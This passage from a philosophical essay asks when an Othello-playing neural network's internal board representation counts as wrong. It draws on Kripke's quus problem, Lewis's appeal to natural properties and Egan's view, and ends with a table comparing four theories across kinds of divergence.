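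The situation is different if even complete information would not favour either standard. Suppose half the training games come from official Othello and half from a variant in which a stuck player places a disc on any empty square, but nobody gets stuck in any of them. Someone who inspected every game and every change to the weights would find nothing that favoured either set of rules. If the network then receives a list of moves in which White is stuck after move 41, the disc from move 42 is Black's in official Othello and White's in the variant.

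A consumer-based theory can still give an answer if the list comes from a particular game. But if a researcher just types the list into the network, no game is in play, and the theory has no owner to compare with the reading until the researcher chooses one. In that case, there seems to be no fact about which standard applies.

The philosopher Saul Kripke described a more general problem of this kind in 1982. In his example, someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their past answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule Kripke called "quus", which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes this the right answer, since the person might have meant quus all along and should then have said 5.

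The fact that the person was always disposed to answer 125 doesn't make that answer correct, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. For a network, we can find out exactly what it will do by running it. An odd-or-even network will treat the disc from move 42 as White's. If its dispositions determined the standard, this reading would be correct, and so would everything else it did.

We can invent a rule like quus for any network. For the original Othello-GPT, the rule could follow official Othello except after one list of moves that never occurred in training, where it reverses the owner of E4. The training games fit this rule perfectly. If such rules count, there is no fact about the right reading in that position, and we could invent a similar rule for any other new position. One response, which David Lewis defended in the 1980s, is that some properties and rules are more natural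 candidates for meaning than others, which would exclude quus and the reversal of E4.

It may not help with the forfeits, because both candidates are reasonable games. A closer comparison is someone who has only added hours on a clock and never gone past 12. Their answers fit ordinary addition and clock arithmetic equally well, and both rules seem natural, so 9 + 5 could be 14 or 2.

Even then, indeterminacy removes the standard only for discs on which the candidate boards differ. The answer 6 to 9 + 5 is wrong under either rule, and representing an occupied square as empty after move 42 is wrong under both official Othello and the variant. These cases count against Egan's view that a theory has to give a state determinate accuracy conditions before it can count any use of that state as a misrepresentation.

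### What the four views imply

| Divergence | Designer's purpose | Stipulated task or target | Egan's gloss | Indeterminacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: a misread disc in a rare position | Wrong for both the legal-move generator and the imitator | Wrong if the task includes the position | Wrong when explaining play in official Othello | Wrong, if we exclude rules like quus |
| False rule: D4 read as Black's after C4 and C3 | Wrong for a model of official Othello, right for an imitator of the club | Depends on which games score the moves | Right when explaining success at the program's games, wrong when explaining tournament failures | Right in the program's games, because training separated the boards |
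| Coinciding cue: a disc after a forfeit | Wrong if the designer wanted official Othello | No verdict without forfeits in the task, and otherwise depends on the scoring | Wrong if the gloss is "owner", right if it is "odd or even" | No fact where the candidate boards differ and no game is in play |
| Idle distinction: a disc that affects no later move | Wrong only if the job requires the disc's colour | Wrong if the target property is the board, harmless if it is the legal moves | Wrong only if the gloss includes the disc | No fact unless other positions give the reading a content |

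A small change in how the network is used can change whether the designer counts an idle disc's colour as wrong. A designer who only wants legal moves doesn't need the disc's colour. But if the designer displays the internal board to spectators, they will see a white disc where there should be a black one, and the display is wrong. On Egan's view, a researcher might include the disc in the gloss just because it is simpler to describe all 64 squares the same way.

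A designer's purpose can also settle whether the first player's discs are black or white, which training on moves can't. The designer of a display has to choose a colour for "mine" on each turn, and the rules of official Othello make one choice correct. The network has no part in that choice, so reversed colours are a mistake in the display.
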